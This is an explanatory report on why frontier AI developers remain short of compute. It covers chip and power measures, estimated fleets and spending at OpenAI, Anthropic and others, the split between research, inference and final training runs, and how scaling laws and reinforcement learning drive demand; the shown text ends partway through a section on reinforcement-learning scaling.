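# Compute as the limit on frontier AI research: why the largest labs never have enough

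## What does it mean to say that compute limits AI research?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, installed in data centres by the tens of thousands. The "frontier developers" are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the few other firms that train the most capable general models. They have more compute than any other AI developers and still say they do not have enough.

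Researchers at Nvidia, whose chips run most of these models, are also short of chips. Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*, interviewed Bryan Catanzaro, who leads the company's applied deep learning research, in April 2026. He told her that his teams' main complaint is that they want higher limits on their use of graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip). When he raises this with the chief executive, Jensen Huang, Huang replies, "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold." Catanzaro credits the shortage for the efficiency of Nemotron, his group's family of freely downloadable models, which needs comparatively few GPUs. His account deserves some skepticism, because a chip maker loses nothing by telling people that its own scientists have to wait for chips. Even if the account is accurate, it doesn't establish whether Nvidia's research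 would go much faster with more chips, or whether Huang is making a mistake by selling them.

### Chips, operations and gigawatts

AI chips are better than a laptop's ordinary processor at training and running models because most of the arithmetic can happen in parallel, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP measure the size of a job, and FLOP per second measure the speed of a chip. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Real jobs run well below this peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

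Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a simple formula to get from operations to money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the job achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. At 25% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on chips of the H100's speed needs about 1.1 million chip-hours, which is a thousand chips for 47 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $2.2 million. Both utilisation and price are uncertain. For ordinary training, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00, which puts the cost of the same run between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. A dollar figure for a training run is therefore likely to be off by a factor of two or so, even if nobody has misreported anything.

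Fleets mix chips of several makes, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, describes the method in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). A chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations is divided by the H100's, then multiplied by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, an in-house AI chip, runs at about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion relies on specifications, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that real performance can diverge from them. For example, an H800 counts as one H100-equivalent because the two chips have the same peak speed, but the H800 has slower memory and slower links to other chips, so Denain and Wu assume a lower utilisation for it.

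Companies often prefer to describe their compute in terms of electrical power. OpenAI has disclosed about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for some 1.5 million average American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to roughly 103,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for 2025. Electrical capacity grew a little over ninefold while computing capacity grew about seventeenfold, so by these estimates OpenAI got about 1.8 times as much compute from each gigawatt at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2023. A figure in gigawatts may also cover either the chips alone or the whole building, which typically draws about twice as much.

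AI developers use their chips mainly for three things: experiments, final training runs and inference. Experiments test ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and produce models that are never released. A final training run produces the version of a model that the company releases. Inference means running a finished model, for customers or for the company's own staff. At the few companies for which estimates exist, experiments appear to take more of the research budget than final training runs do. Inference competes with both for chips, and customers notice when there isn't enough capacity for it. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic told subscribers they would hit their usage limits sooner at peak hours.

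### Three claims in one complaint

"We never have enough compute" can mean that researchers want more than they get. That is what Catanzaro's teams were saying.

It can also mean that one more unit of compute would be worth more than it costs, in which case the company should acquire it. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 several frontier developers feared they had spent too little, either because they had not foreseen the surge in demand or because they had failed to secure energy, chips or leases in time. Huang, whose company sells the chips, made a similar argument when Nvidia announced its results that February. He said that "compute is revenues" because a company cannot generate tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) without compute, and cannot grow its revenue without tokens (Fortune,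 2026). His argument is a reason to own chips for inference, and if anything a reason to keep them away from researchers.

The complaint can also mean that compute limits progress more than any other input of equal cost, so that a million dollars of chips would speed up research more than a million dollars of salaries or data. Someone who calls compute *the* bottleneck, and not just an expensive nuisance, seems to mean something like this. Unmet requests for compute don't establish this claim, and neither does a good case for buying more chips, because there may be an even better case for buying something else.

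### A lab with 100 units

Two terms from economics help distinguish the claims. A constraint is *binding* if relaxing it would improve the result; otherwise it has slack. The *shadow price* of a limited resource is the value that one more unit would add.

Imagine a lab that owns 100 units of compute and has five experiments to choose from. Values and prices are in the same money.

| Experiment | Units needed | Value | Value per unit |
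|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 50 | 2.0 |
| B | 25 | 40 | 1.6 |
| C | 25 | 30 | 1.2 |
| D | 25 | 20 | 0.8 |
| E | 25 | 10 | 0.4 |

The lab runs A to D, for a total value of 140, and E waits. Compute is binding, because another 25 units would let E go ahead and add 10. That makes the shadow price 0.4 per unit. (This assumes that the lab can buy a block of 25, or that a smaller version of E would yield a proportionate part of its value. If neither holds, a single extra unit is worth nothing.)

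If the market price is 0.3 per unit, 25 more units cost 7.5 and bring in 10, so the lab should buy them. At a price of 0.5 they cost 12.5 and still bring in 10, so it should not. In both cases the researcher who proposed E has a decent idea, is refused compute and has to wait. She is equally short of compute at either price, but at 0.5 she is short because the lab has declined to lose 2.5. Compute is also binding at both prices, so the fact that it is binding does not by itself mean the lab should buy more.

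The shadow price depends on the list of ideas as much as on the fleet. If the lab has 125 units, it can run all five experiments, so an extra unit adds nothing and the shadow price is zero. Suppose instead that the lab has 100 units and a researcher thinks of a sixth experiment, which also needs 25 units and is worth 45. The new experiment replaces D, which becomes the best idea in the queue. The shadow price doubles to 0.8, even though the lab still has 100 units.

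Nvidia's case differs because it gives up a sale when it keeps a chip. Goldman puts the price of such chips at over $30,000. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.9% for the quarter to April 26, 2026, and if that company-wide figure held for each chip, a $30,000 one would cost about $7,500 to supply. A research project that got $15,000 of value from that chip would be worth more than the cost of supplying it but less than a customer would pay. "Those are sold" would then be the right answer, as it is for the imaginary lab when the price is 0.5. Whether it was right in Nvidia's case depends on the value of the research, which is much harder to know than the price of a chip. Catanzaro seems to understand this. He told Goldman that Nemotron concerns "Nvidia's future" and is not a science project, which is an argument about the value of the research rather than the length of the queue.

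Compute can be worth buying and still not be the tightest limit. At the same price of 0.3 per unit, the lab could run E on new chips for 7.5, which is worth it for a gain of 10. But if an engineer could rewrite the software for 5 so that each experiment needs 20 units instead of 25, all five would fit into the 100 units the lab already has. The lab would get the same gain for two-thirds of the money. Nemotron looks like a real case in which a team improved efficiency to make up for chips it could not get, though nobody has published what that work cost or how many GPUs it saved.

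### What would count as evidence

There is plenty of evidence that researchers want more compute than they get, in the form of queues: refused requests, waiting times and quarrels over quotas. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a story by Wall Street Journal reporters in Hindustan Times, reports that Google cut the allocation of a team under Noam Shazeer, a researcher it had spent $2.7 billion to bring back. It also cites people familiar with the matter who describe Demis Hassabis, until August the head of Google DeepMind, as frustrated at how little compute went to long-term research. Such queues are to be expected, because researchers do not usually pay for chips themselves, and people ask for more of what costs them nothing. A queue is informative only if we know which experiments are in it, since experiments worth 0.4 per unit and experiments worth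 0.04 can make queues of the same length.

A company that keeps buying compute at the market price evidently expects each additional unit to be worth at least that much. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to SemiAnalysis figures in the Wall Street Journal story, even though the chip's heyday was 2023 and 2024. Nvidia is buying compute too, regardless of what Huang tells Catanzaro. Its research and development expenses in the quarter to April 2026 rose 58% from a year earlier, to $6.3 billion, and it named a 112% increase in compute and infrastructure as one of the main causes. It also expects to take on leases worth $32.4 billion over their terms, mostly for data centres to support its own research and development. The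 Journal story also lists Nvidia among the companies that rent computing power from a broker, San Francisco Compute.

This is much better evidence than a queue, but one weakness is that the price depends on how it is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. A lab that values one more chip-hour at $3 should buy at the transaction price but not at the advertised one.

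Companies also buy compute for uses other than research. A company may be buying mainly to serve customers, in which case its spending is little evidence of what one more experiment is worth. Similarly, Techstrong.it, a trade publication, describes Nvidia's internal cloud as serving everything from chip design to model development, so the 112% in Nvidia's research expenses is not all AI research. Buyers can also misjudge their needs, and Wall Street Journal reporters found that some companies sign for more capacity than they need as a hedge.

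Prices also understate the shortage in other ways. *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) describes Indian firms that have the money for chips but still wait months for delivery. Sheetal Lalwani, a co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said he wished he could spend more on GPUs, and that suppliers had promised him his in three to six months. Another chip is presumably worth more to him than the list price, but the list price does not show how much more. A firm that could buy freely would keep buying until the next unit was worth only its price. If one more unit stays worth more than its price for long, something other than price must be limiting purchases, such as the lead time between ordering capacity and being able to use it. This does not mean that the world has run out of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use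 most AI compute* estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers.

Showing that compute limits progress more than anything else of equal cost requires an estimate of how much research a different mix of inputs would have produced. Queues and prices can't provide that. The estimate needs what economists call a production function, a formula that relates research labour and compute to research progress. In Nvidia's accounts, pay and benefits in research rose by 31% while compute and infrastructure rose by 112%, but these percentages measure spending, and higher rents would increase the compute bill without adding any chips. Comparing them also treats labour and compute as alternatives, when most experiments need both. If nobody at the imaginary lab has time to run experiment E, another 25 units of compute will add nothing, and if there are no spare units, neither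 will another researcher.

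## How much compute do the largest developers have, and where does it go?

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its electrical capacity year by year. For the others, analysts have to work from leaked memos, reported cloud bills, estimates of what particular data centres hold and parent companies' accounts. In September 2026, Epoch AI combined this evidence to estimate how much compute five developers use for research, training and inference. The estimates include compute on rented chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

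| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own capacity figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's fleet and a guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's fleet and a guess at the lab's share |
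| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its data centres in Memphis |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is much smaller than the error in either figure, so nobody outside the two companies knows which had more compute.

### How Epoch gets from power to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's chip fleet from the 1.9 gigawatts of power that the company disclosed for the end of 2025. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales roughly a quarter earlier, and divides the power among them according to how much each type of server draws. Epoch puts 90% probability on the 1.9 gigawatts covering only the computing equipment. If the figure covers whole buildings, OpenAI's fleet would be smaller, at a little over a million H100-equivalents.

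A second method divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the going price of a chip-hour. It gives 1.64 million for the end of 2025, close to the first method's 1.74 million. The close match may be partly luck, because the two methods give 506,000 and 384,000 for the end of 2024, which differ by about a third.

The figure for Anthropic comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI has an obvious interest in making a rival look small, so Epoch widens the interval. The memo also doesn't fit the cloud bills very well. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, while the memo implies that it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Perhaps most of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, or perhaps the in-house chips it rents from Amazon and Google are cheaper than Nvidia's. As a partial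 check, Epoch estimates that Project Rainier, the Indiana site Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic also rents many other chips, so a total above a million is believable.

Frontier AI's share of compute is harder to estimate at Google and Meta because both companies also use their chips for many other things. Google had around five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders but also sells Gemini, DeepMind's model, to companies. DeepMind shares the other half with the systems that choose what people see on Google's products. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and third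 parties guessed that roughly half of its compute went to ranking posts and advertisements in mid-2025. Meta has since moved towards frontier AI and rented extra capacity, so that guess is probably out of date.

All of these stocks date from December 2025, and they change quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about two million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than OpenAI's whole fleet in December 2025. Anthropic also agreed in 2026 to rent some of the compute in the table: all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

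### Spending through 2026

Figures for spending are more recent than figures for chips. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023. Press reports put its spending at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, so it grew almost sixfold in 2024 and less than threefold in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, which is close to $40 billion at an annual rate. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and it has committed about $50 billion for 2026.

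Spending has been higher than forecast. In April, *the great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI and Anthropic expected to spend nearly $65 billion between them in 2026. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of the year. If OpenAI spends its $50 billion, the two companies will have passed the forecast without counting Anthropic's fourth quarter.

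Part of the growth in Anthropic's spending reflects higher prices. Its third-quarter bill was 4.8 times that of a year earlier, but it included $5 billion for short-term capacity, which the company called significantly more expensive than its multi-year contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). If the premium was 50%, the $5 billion bought what $3.3 billion would buy under a long contract, and at constant prices Anthropic's compute would have grown about fourfold (assuming it bought little short-term capacity in 2025). Better chips have the opposite effect, because they increase the computing power each dollar buys, historically by roughly 30% a year according to Epoch.

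The closest available proxy for spending by DeepMind and Meta's lab is their parent companies' capital spending, and it is a rough one. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected total for the large cloud companies at almost $700 billion for the year. That total includes leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, and much of the capacity it pays for will serve outside customers, including Anthropic.

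### A growing share of the world's chips

The five medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. Epoch estimates that about 16 million were running if the delay is one quarter and about 12 million if it is two, which would give the five developers 38% or 51% of the world's working AI compute. In May, Epoch concluded from rougher numbers that the share was probably below half, but warned that those numbers were more tentative than its usual work. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20%. The compute outside the five developers runs smaller developers' models, freely downloadable models, recommendation systems, and models for fields such as biology and robotics.

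A developer's compute equals its share of the world's compute multiplied by the world total, so the growth rates multiply too:

growth in a developer's compute = growth in world compute × growth in its share

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, so its share rose by about a third. A developer with a small share can keep this up for a while by outbidding other users. But its share must eventually stop rising, and then its compute can grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips.

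In an example from Epoch, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. More recent Epoch data suggest this could happen sooner. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's installed compute eventually grows at that rate and the two developers still quadruple theirs, they pass 80% in about three years.

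After that, the frontier developers' compute could keep growing fourfold only if the world's stock grew nearly as fast. Epoch estimates that the whole industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Without that speedup, progress could still continue, because a flat budget adds chips every year and chips keep improving. But the frontier developers could no longer count on growing their compute faster than chip production.

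### Research or customers

The best-known estimate of how a frontier developer divides its compute is now two years old. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. The figures came from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years", so they showed only one year's portion of a larger expense. Epoch assumed the period was two years, doubled the $1 billion and added it to the $3 billion. Assuming three years instead would only raise research's share of the total from 74% to 77%.

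By 2025, OpenAI's compute had shifted to a roughly even split between research and inference, according to Epoch. Anthropic leaned more towards research that year. It reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training, which Epoch treats as research compute, and about $2.7 billion on inference.

The newest breakdown of compute spending comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26. Companies must file this document with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic put its compute and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion for the same months of 2025. Anthropic also reported a cost of revenue, the expense of delivering what customers paid for, of $2.38 billion.

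The percentages that the press has since quoted come from Downing's (2026) article for the magazine Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, not from Anthropic. Even if the entire cost of revenue went on compute, serving customers would account for only 27% of the $8.95 billion. Downing puts training, research and internal use at 66% or more, or at least $5.9 billion. The remaining 7% or so, about $0.6 billion, could belong in either category. Part of this may be for people who use Claude (Anthropic's model) for free, if Anthropic books their compute outside the cost of revenue.

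| Developer and period | Compute spending | Share for research | Source of the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about 74% | Investor documents and Epoch's assumption |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about 50% | Reported figures |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | about 60% | Reported figures |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at least 66% | Company totals and Downing's arithmetic |

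The four rows cover about $39 billion, and about $23 billion of that, or 60%, went to research. Most of the compute whose use is known therefore goes to research, but the margin is moderate and the evidence has several weaknesses. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that may amount to up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. If those chips counted as OpenAI's, research would have taken about 40% of its compute in 2025. The table also leaves out DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which together have about half of the five developers' compute.

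"Research" in the last row is also a broad category, because it includes the staff's own use of Claude. That use is probably large, since Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A company about to sell shares also has a reason to label compute as research, because research compute doesn't reduce the margin it reports on its sales. Its legal liability for false statements in such a filing limits how far it can take this.

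Anthropic has amended the filing several times, most recently on November 17 in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The November 2 amendment added the third quarter. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in those three months, more than in the whole first half, and the company had signed purchase and lease commitments of $895.4 billion. Downing's percentages don't cover this quarter and may no longer hold. Anthropic manages its capacity as a single pool and assigns it wherever it is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), so the split can change from one quarter to the next.

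Because research and customers draw on the same pool of chips, the way a developer divides them also indicates how much it values research compute. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half, nearly $7 for each dollar of cost of revenue, and it says that "customer demand exceeds available compute". It could presumably have earned more that year by moving chips from experiments to customers. Its managers chose to keep most of the chips on research and internal use, which suggests that they value the marginal experiment at least as highly as the sales they gave up. This is better evidence than a chip purchase, since the chips could be for any use. But the $7 is an average, and additional sales could bring in far less per dollar of cost.

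### How little goes into final training runs

Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on research compute at OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies disclosed their research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Research compute | Period | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
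| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

The totals come from the investor documents and the two prospectuses, but the cost of the final runs is an outside estimate for all three companies. Denain and Wu listed the models each company released, allowing about three months between paying for the compute and releasing the model. For most of the models, they estimated the number of training operations and converted it into dollars with the formula for chip-hours.

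GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the roughly $500 million that Epoch attributes to all of OpenAI's final training runs in the period. Epoch had better evidence about the model's cluster than about the number of operations, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips, the training time and the price per chip-hour. Its ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges give about 185 million chip-hours and $390 million. With all three inputs at the top of their ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion. That is still less than a quarter of $5 billion, so the estimate would have to be very wrong for final runs to be the main expense.

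MiniMax's share is less certain because a large part of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%, in line with the other two, but this figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Denain and Wu had thought that companies behind the frontier might spend a larger part of their budget on final runs, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

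The estimated share for final runs has errors in both directions. Z.ai's total covers only the compute it bought from outside suppliers, so adding its own machines would lower the share. The final runs leave out models that a company trained for particular customers and never released, and including them would raise it. Denain and Wu put utilisation in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The lower range would make that stage of a final run more expensive.

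A more basic problem is that the shares measure spending rather than operations. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while people find the fault. If final runs took 10% of the spending and ran at 35% utilisation, while everything else ran at 15%, they would perform about 21% of the operations, which is double their share of the cost but still a minority.

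The evidence is reasonably good that most research compute did not go into training released models, at least at these three companies in 2024 and 2025. Once inference is included, only about 7 cents of each dollar OpenAI spent on compute in 2024 paid for a final training run. Some of the rest still contributed to the released models indirectly, because it was used to generate artificial training data or to find out which designs to use. OpenAI's fleet grew more than fourfold in the year after that estimate, so the 10% may have changed.

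## Why does a larger supply of compute not satisfy the demand for it?

OpenAI is still buying compute after expanding its supply roughly seventeenfold in two years, so more compute must still be valuable to it. Its researchers may ask for more because they get it for free, but that doesn't explain why the company keeps paying. There are several possible reasons, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

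### How much compute a small improvement takes

The oldest explanation concerns pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its average error at this task is its *loss*. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power of the training compute, provided that the developer splits the compute well between a larger model and more text:

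loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

A developer must multiply its compute by 0.95^(−20), or about 2.8, to lower the loss by 5%. Lowering it by another 5% requires multiplying by 2.8 again, to nearly eight times the original compute. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revised the split between model size and training text in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan's results implied about 5.5 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but only 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, took about as much compute to train, and did better on most tests. The paper also divided the loss into a part that more compute can remove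 and a part that it can't.

The compute needed for a given improvement depends on how close a model's loss is to the floor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates the floor at 1.9 for its data, with an exponent of 0.093 for the loss above it. With those figures, a model with a loss of 3.8 needs about 3.1 times the compute to cut its loss by 5%, close to Kaplan's 2.8. A model with a loss of 2.4 needs about 19 times, because only 0.5 of its loss lies above the floor. With the steeper exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues found, 0.154, the two factors would be about 2 and 6. The diminishing returns are well established, but the factor of 2.8 is only an example.

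A 5% lower loss can still be worth more than it sounds. The loss is an average over all the text, and most tokens are easy to guess, so a small change in the average can come from a large change on the few tokens that determine whether a proof or a program is correct. The developer also pays for the training run once and sells the result to every customer. If a run costs $400 million, roughly the estimate for GPT-4.5, one 2.8 times as large costs $720 million more. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and kept about 85% of it after the cost of serving customers, so a model that raised half a year's sales by a little over 5% would have covered the extra $720 million. A company with a tenth of the revenue would have needed an increase of more than 50%.

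Some evidence suggests that customers pay for quality. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Each additional point on an index of benchmark scores was associated with a 3.9% higher price. But the index explained only about 10% of the variation in prices, and most customers didn't buy the best models. Even at the 90th percentile, the tokens they bought came from models well below the top of the index. Programmers bought more capable models than translators did, so the premium for a slightly better model probably comes from a limited part of the market.

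### Experiments that grow with the final run

More compute lets a lab run more experiments only if the compute each experiment needs grows more slowly than the supply. A lab with 1,000 units of compute a year might use 100 on its final training run and 500 on testing ideas. If a credible test needs 1% of the compute of the final run, each test takes one unit and the lab can run 500. If the lab's total compute, final run and testing compute all grow tenfold, each test takes ten units, and the 5,000 units set aside for testing are still enough for only 500 tests.

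This works only if the final run grows as fast as the fleet, and in recent years it didn't. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI's fleet grew about seventeenfold over roughly the same period. If the company had kept the same share of its compute for tests, by the end it could have run more than five times as many tests at 1% of the final run's compute. Either its researchers had good uses for the extra tests, or they needed tests larger than 1%.

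Gundlach and colleagues provide the main evidence that small tests can mislead. They measure an innovation by the compute it saves, so a gain of 10× means the new method matches the old one with a tenth of the compute. They trained small transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and LSTMs, which transformers replaced, with at most 29 million parameters. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9× at one level of loss and 29× at a lower, better one. They then extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute budgets of 2023. At that scale, switching to transformers gave a gain of 352×, and Hoffmann's revision of Kaplan's recipe gave another 3.7×. All the other improvements they counted, whose gains don't depend on scale, together added only 2.6×.

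These gains multiply to about 3,360×. That is less than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated for algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023, but more than the gain of under 100× that Gundlach and colleagues can account for at small scale.

They are extrapolating from tiny models across several orders of magnitude, and a slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the multipliers. They also cite an argument by Whitfill that the 22,000× may be about ten times too high, in which case 3,360× more than accounts for the corrected figure. The transformer is also a poor example of an idea that small tests would miss, because although a small test underestimates it, any lab would still adopt a method with a gain of 7.9×.

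Kaplan's recipe is a better example because it did about as well as Hoffmann's at the sizes Kaplan tested and fell behind only at larger ones. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's experiments. A developer that trusted those experiments would have given its large models too many parameters and trained them on too little text.

Most other evidence is more favorable to small tests. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models on 25 collections of text and found that results from models with 150 million parameters correctly showed which of two collections was better for a model with a billion in about 80% of comparisons. With a more sensitive way of scoring answers, several benchmarks were more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the compute. However, a billion parameters is small by current standards, and a lab that makes ten independent choices with 80% accuracy will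 get all ten right only 11% of the time.

Better technique can also let researchers use smaller models. The experiments in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) took more than 20,000 training runs. With the usual settings, small models often ranked datasets in a different order from large ones. With much lower learning rates (how far each training step adjusts the parameters), the correlation between the two rankings rose above 0.92 for all three model designs.

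But there seems to be a limit to how small a test model can be and still predict results for a larger one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), the effects of changing the training data carried over well from models 175 times smaller than the target model, but poorly from models 370 times smaller. If the limit depends on the ratio between the two sizes, test models have to grow as frontier models do, even if each test uses only a small fraction of the target's compute.

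The broadest evidence comes from Barnett (2025). *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 pre-training innovations in two freely downloadable models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible on eight H100s. For the innovations that did take substantial resources, the compute needed doubled every year. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, so if its requirements doubled too, it had enough for about twice as many of these innovations as the year before. The list leaves out failed ideas and innovations that companies kept secret, which may have needed more compute. Still, it suggests that the rising compute needs of experiments use up much, but not all, of the benefit of having more compute.

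The same idea may also be more valuable to a lab with more compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, summarise Gundlach's results as efficiency gains of about 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier. Over five years, these gains compound to about 8× for a small developer and 98× for a large one. If this is right, progress in algorithms gives the largest developers another reason to buy compute.

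### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the first such drop between successive GPT models. Epoch AI attributes the drop to new methods of post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Around September 2024, researchers found effective ways to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. In Epoch's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training. With the new methods, a model could match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate and depends on the benchmark.

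OpenAI's total use of compute didn't fall. Epoch put OpenAI's spending on research compute for 2025 at about $9 billion, nearly double the year before, although that figure was a projection from press reports. The new methods took a lot of testing, which is slow on a large model because the model has to attempt each task many times. Epoch thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model partly because it lacked the time and the compute for experiments to apply the methods at GPT-4.5's scale while Anthropic was beating it at coding. Epoch is inferring this from outside the company, but if it is right, a shortage of compute for experiments helped make the final training run smaller.

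The saving was also unlikely to last. According to one estimate that Epoch cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Two increases would raise post-training spending from $2 million to $200 million and the total to $220 million, more than the original cost of GPT-4.5 in the illustration. Epoch therefore expected in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

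Reinforcement learning does have diminishing returns, and they may be sharper than those of pre-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on measuring them. They fitted the share of problems that a model solves with an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

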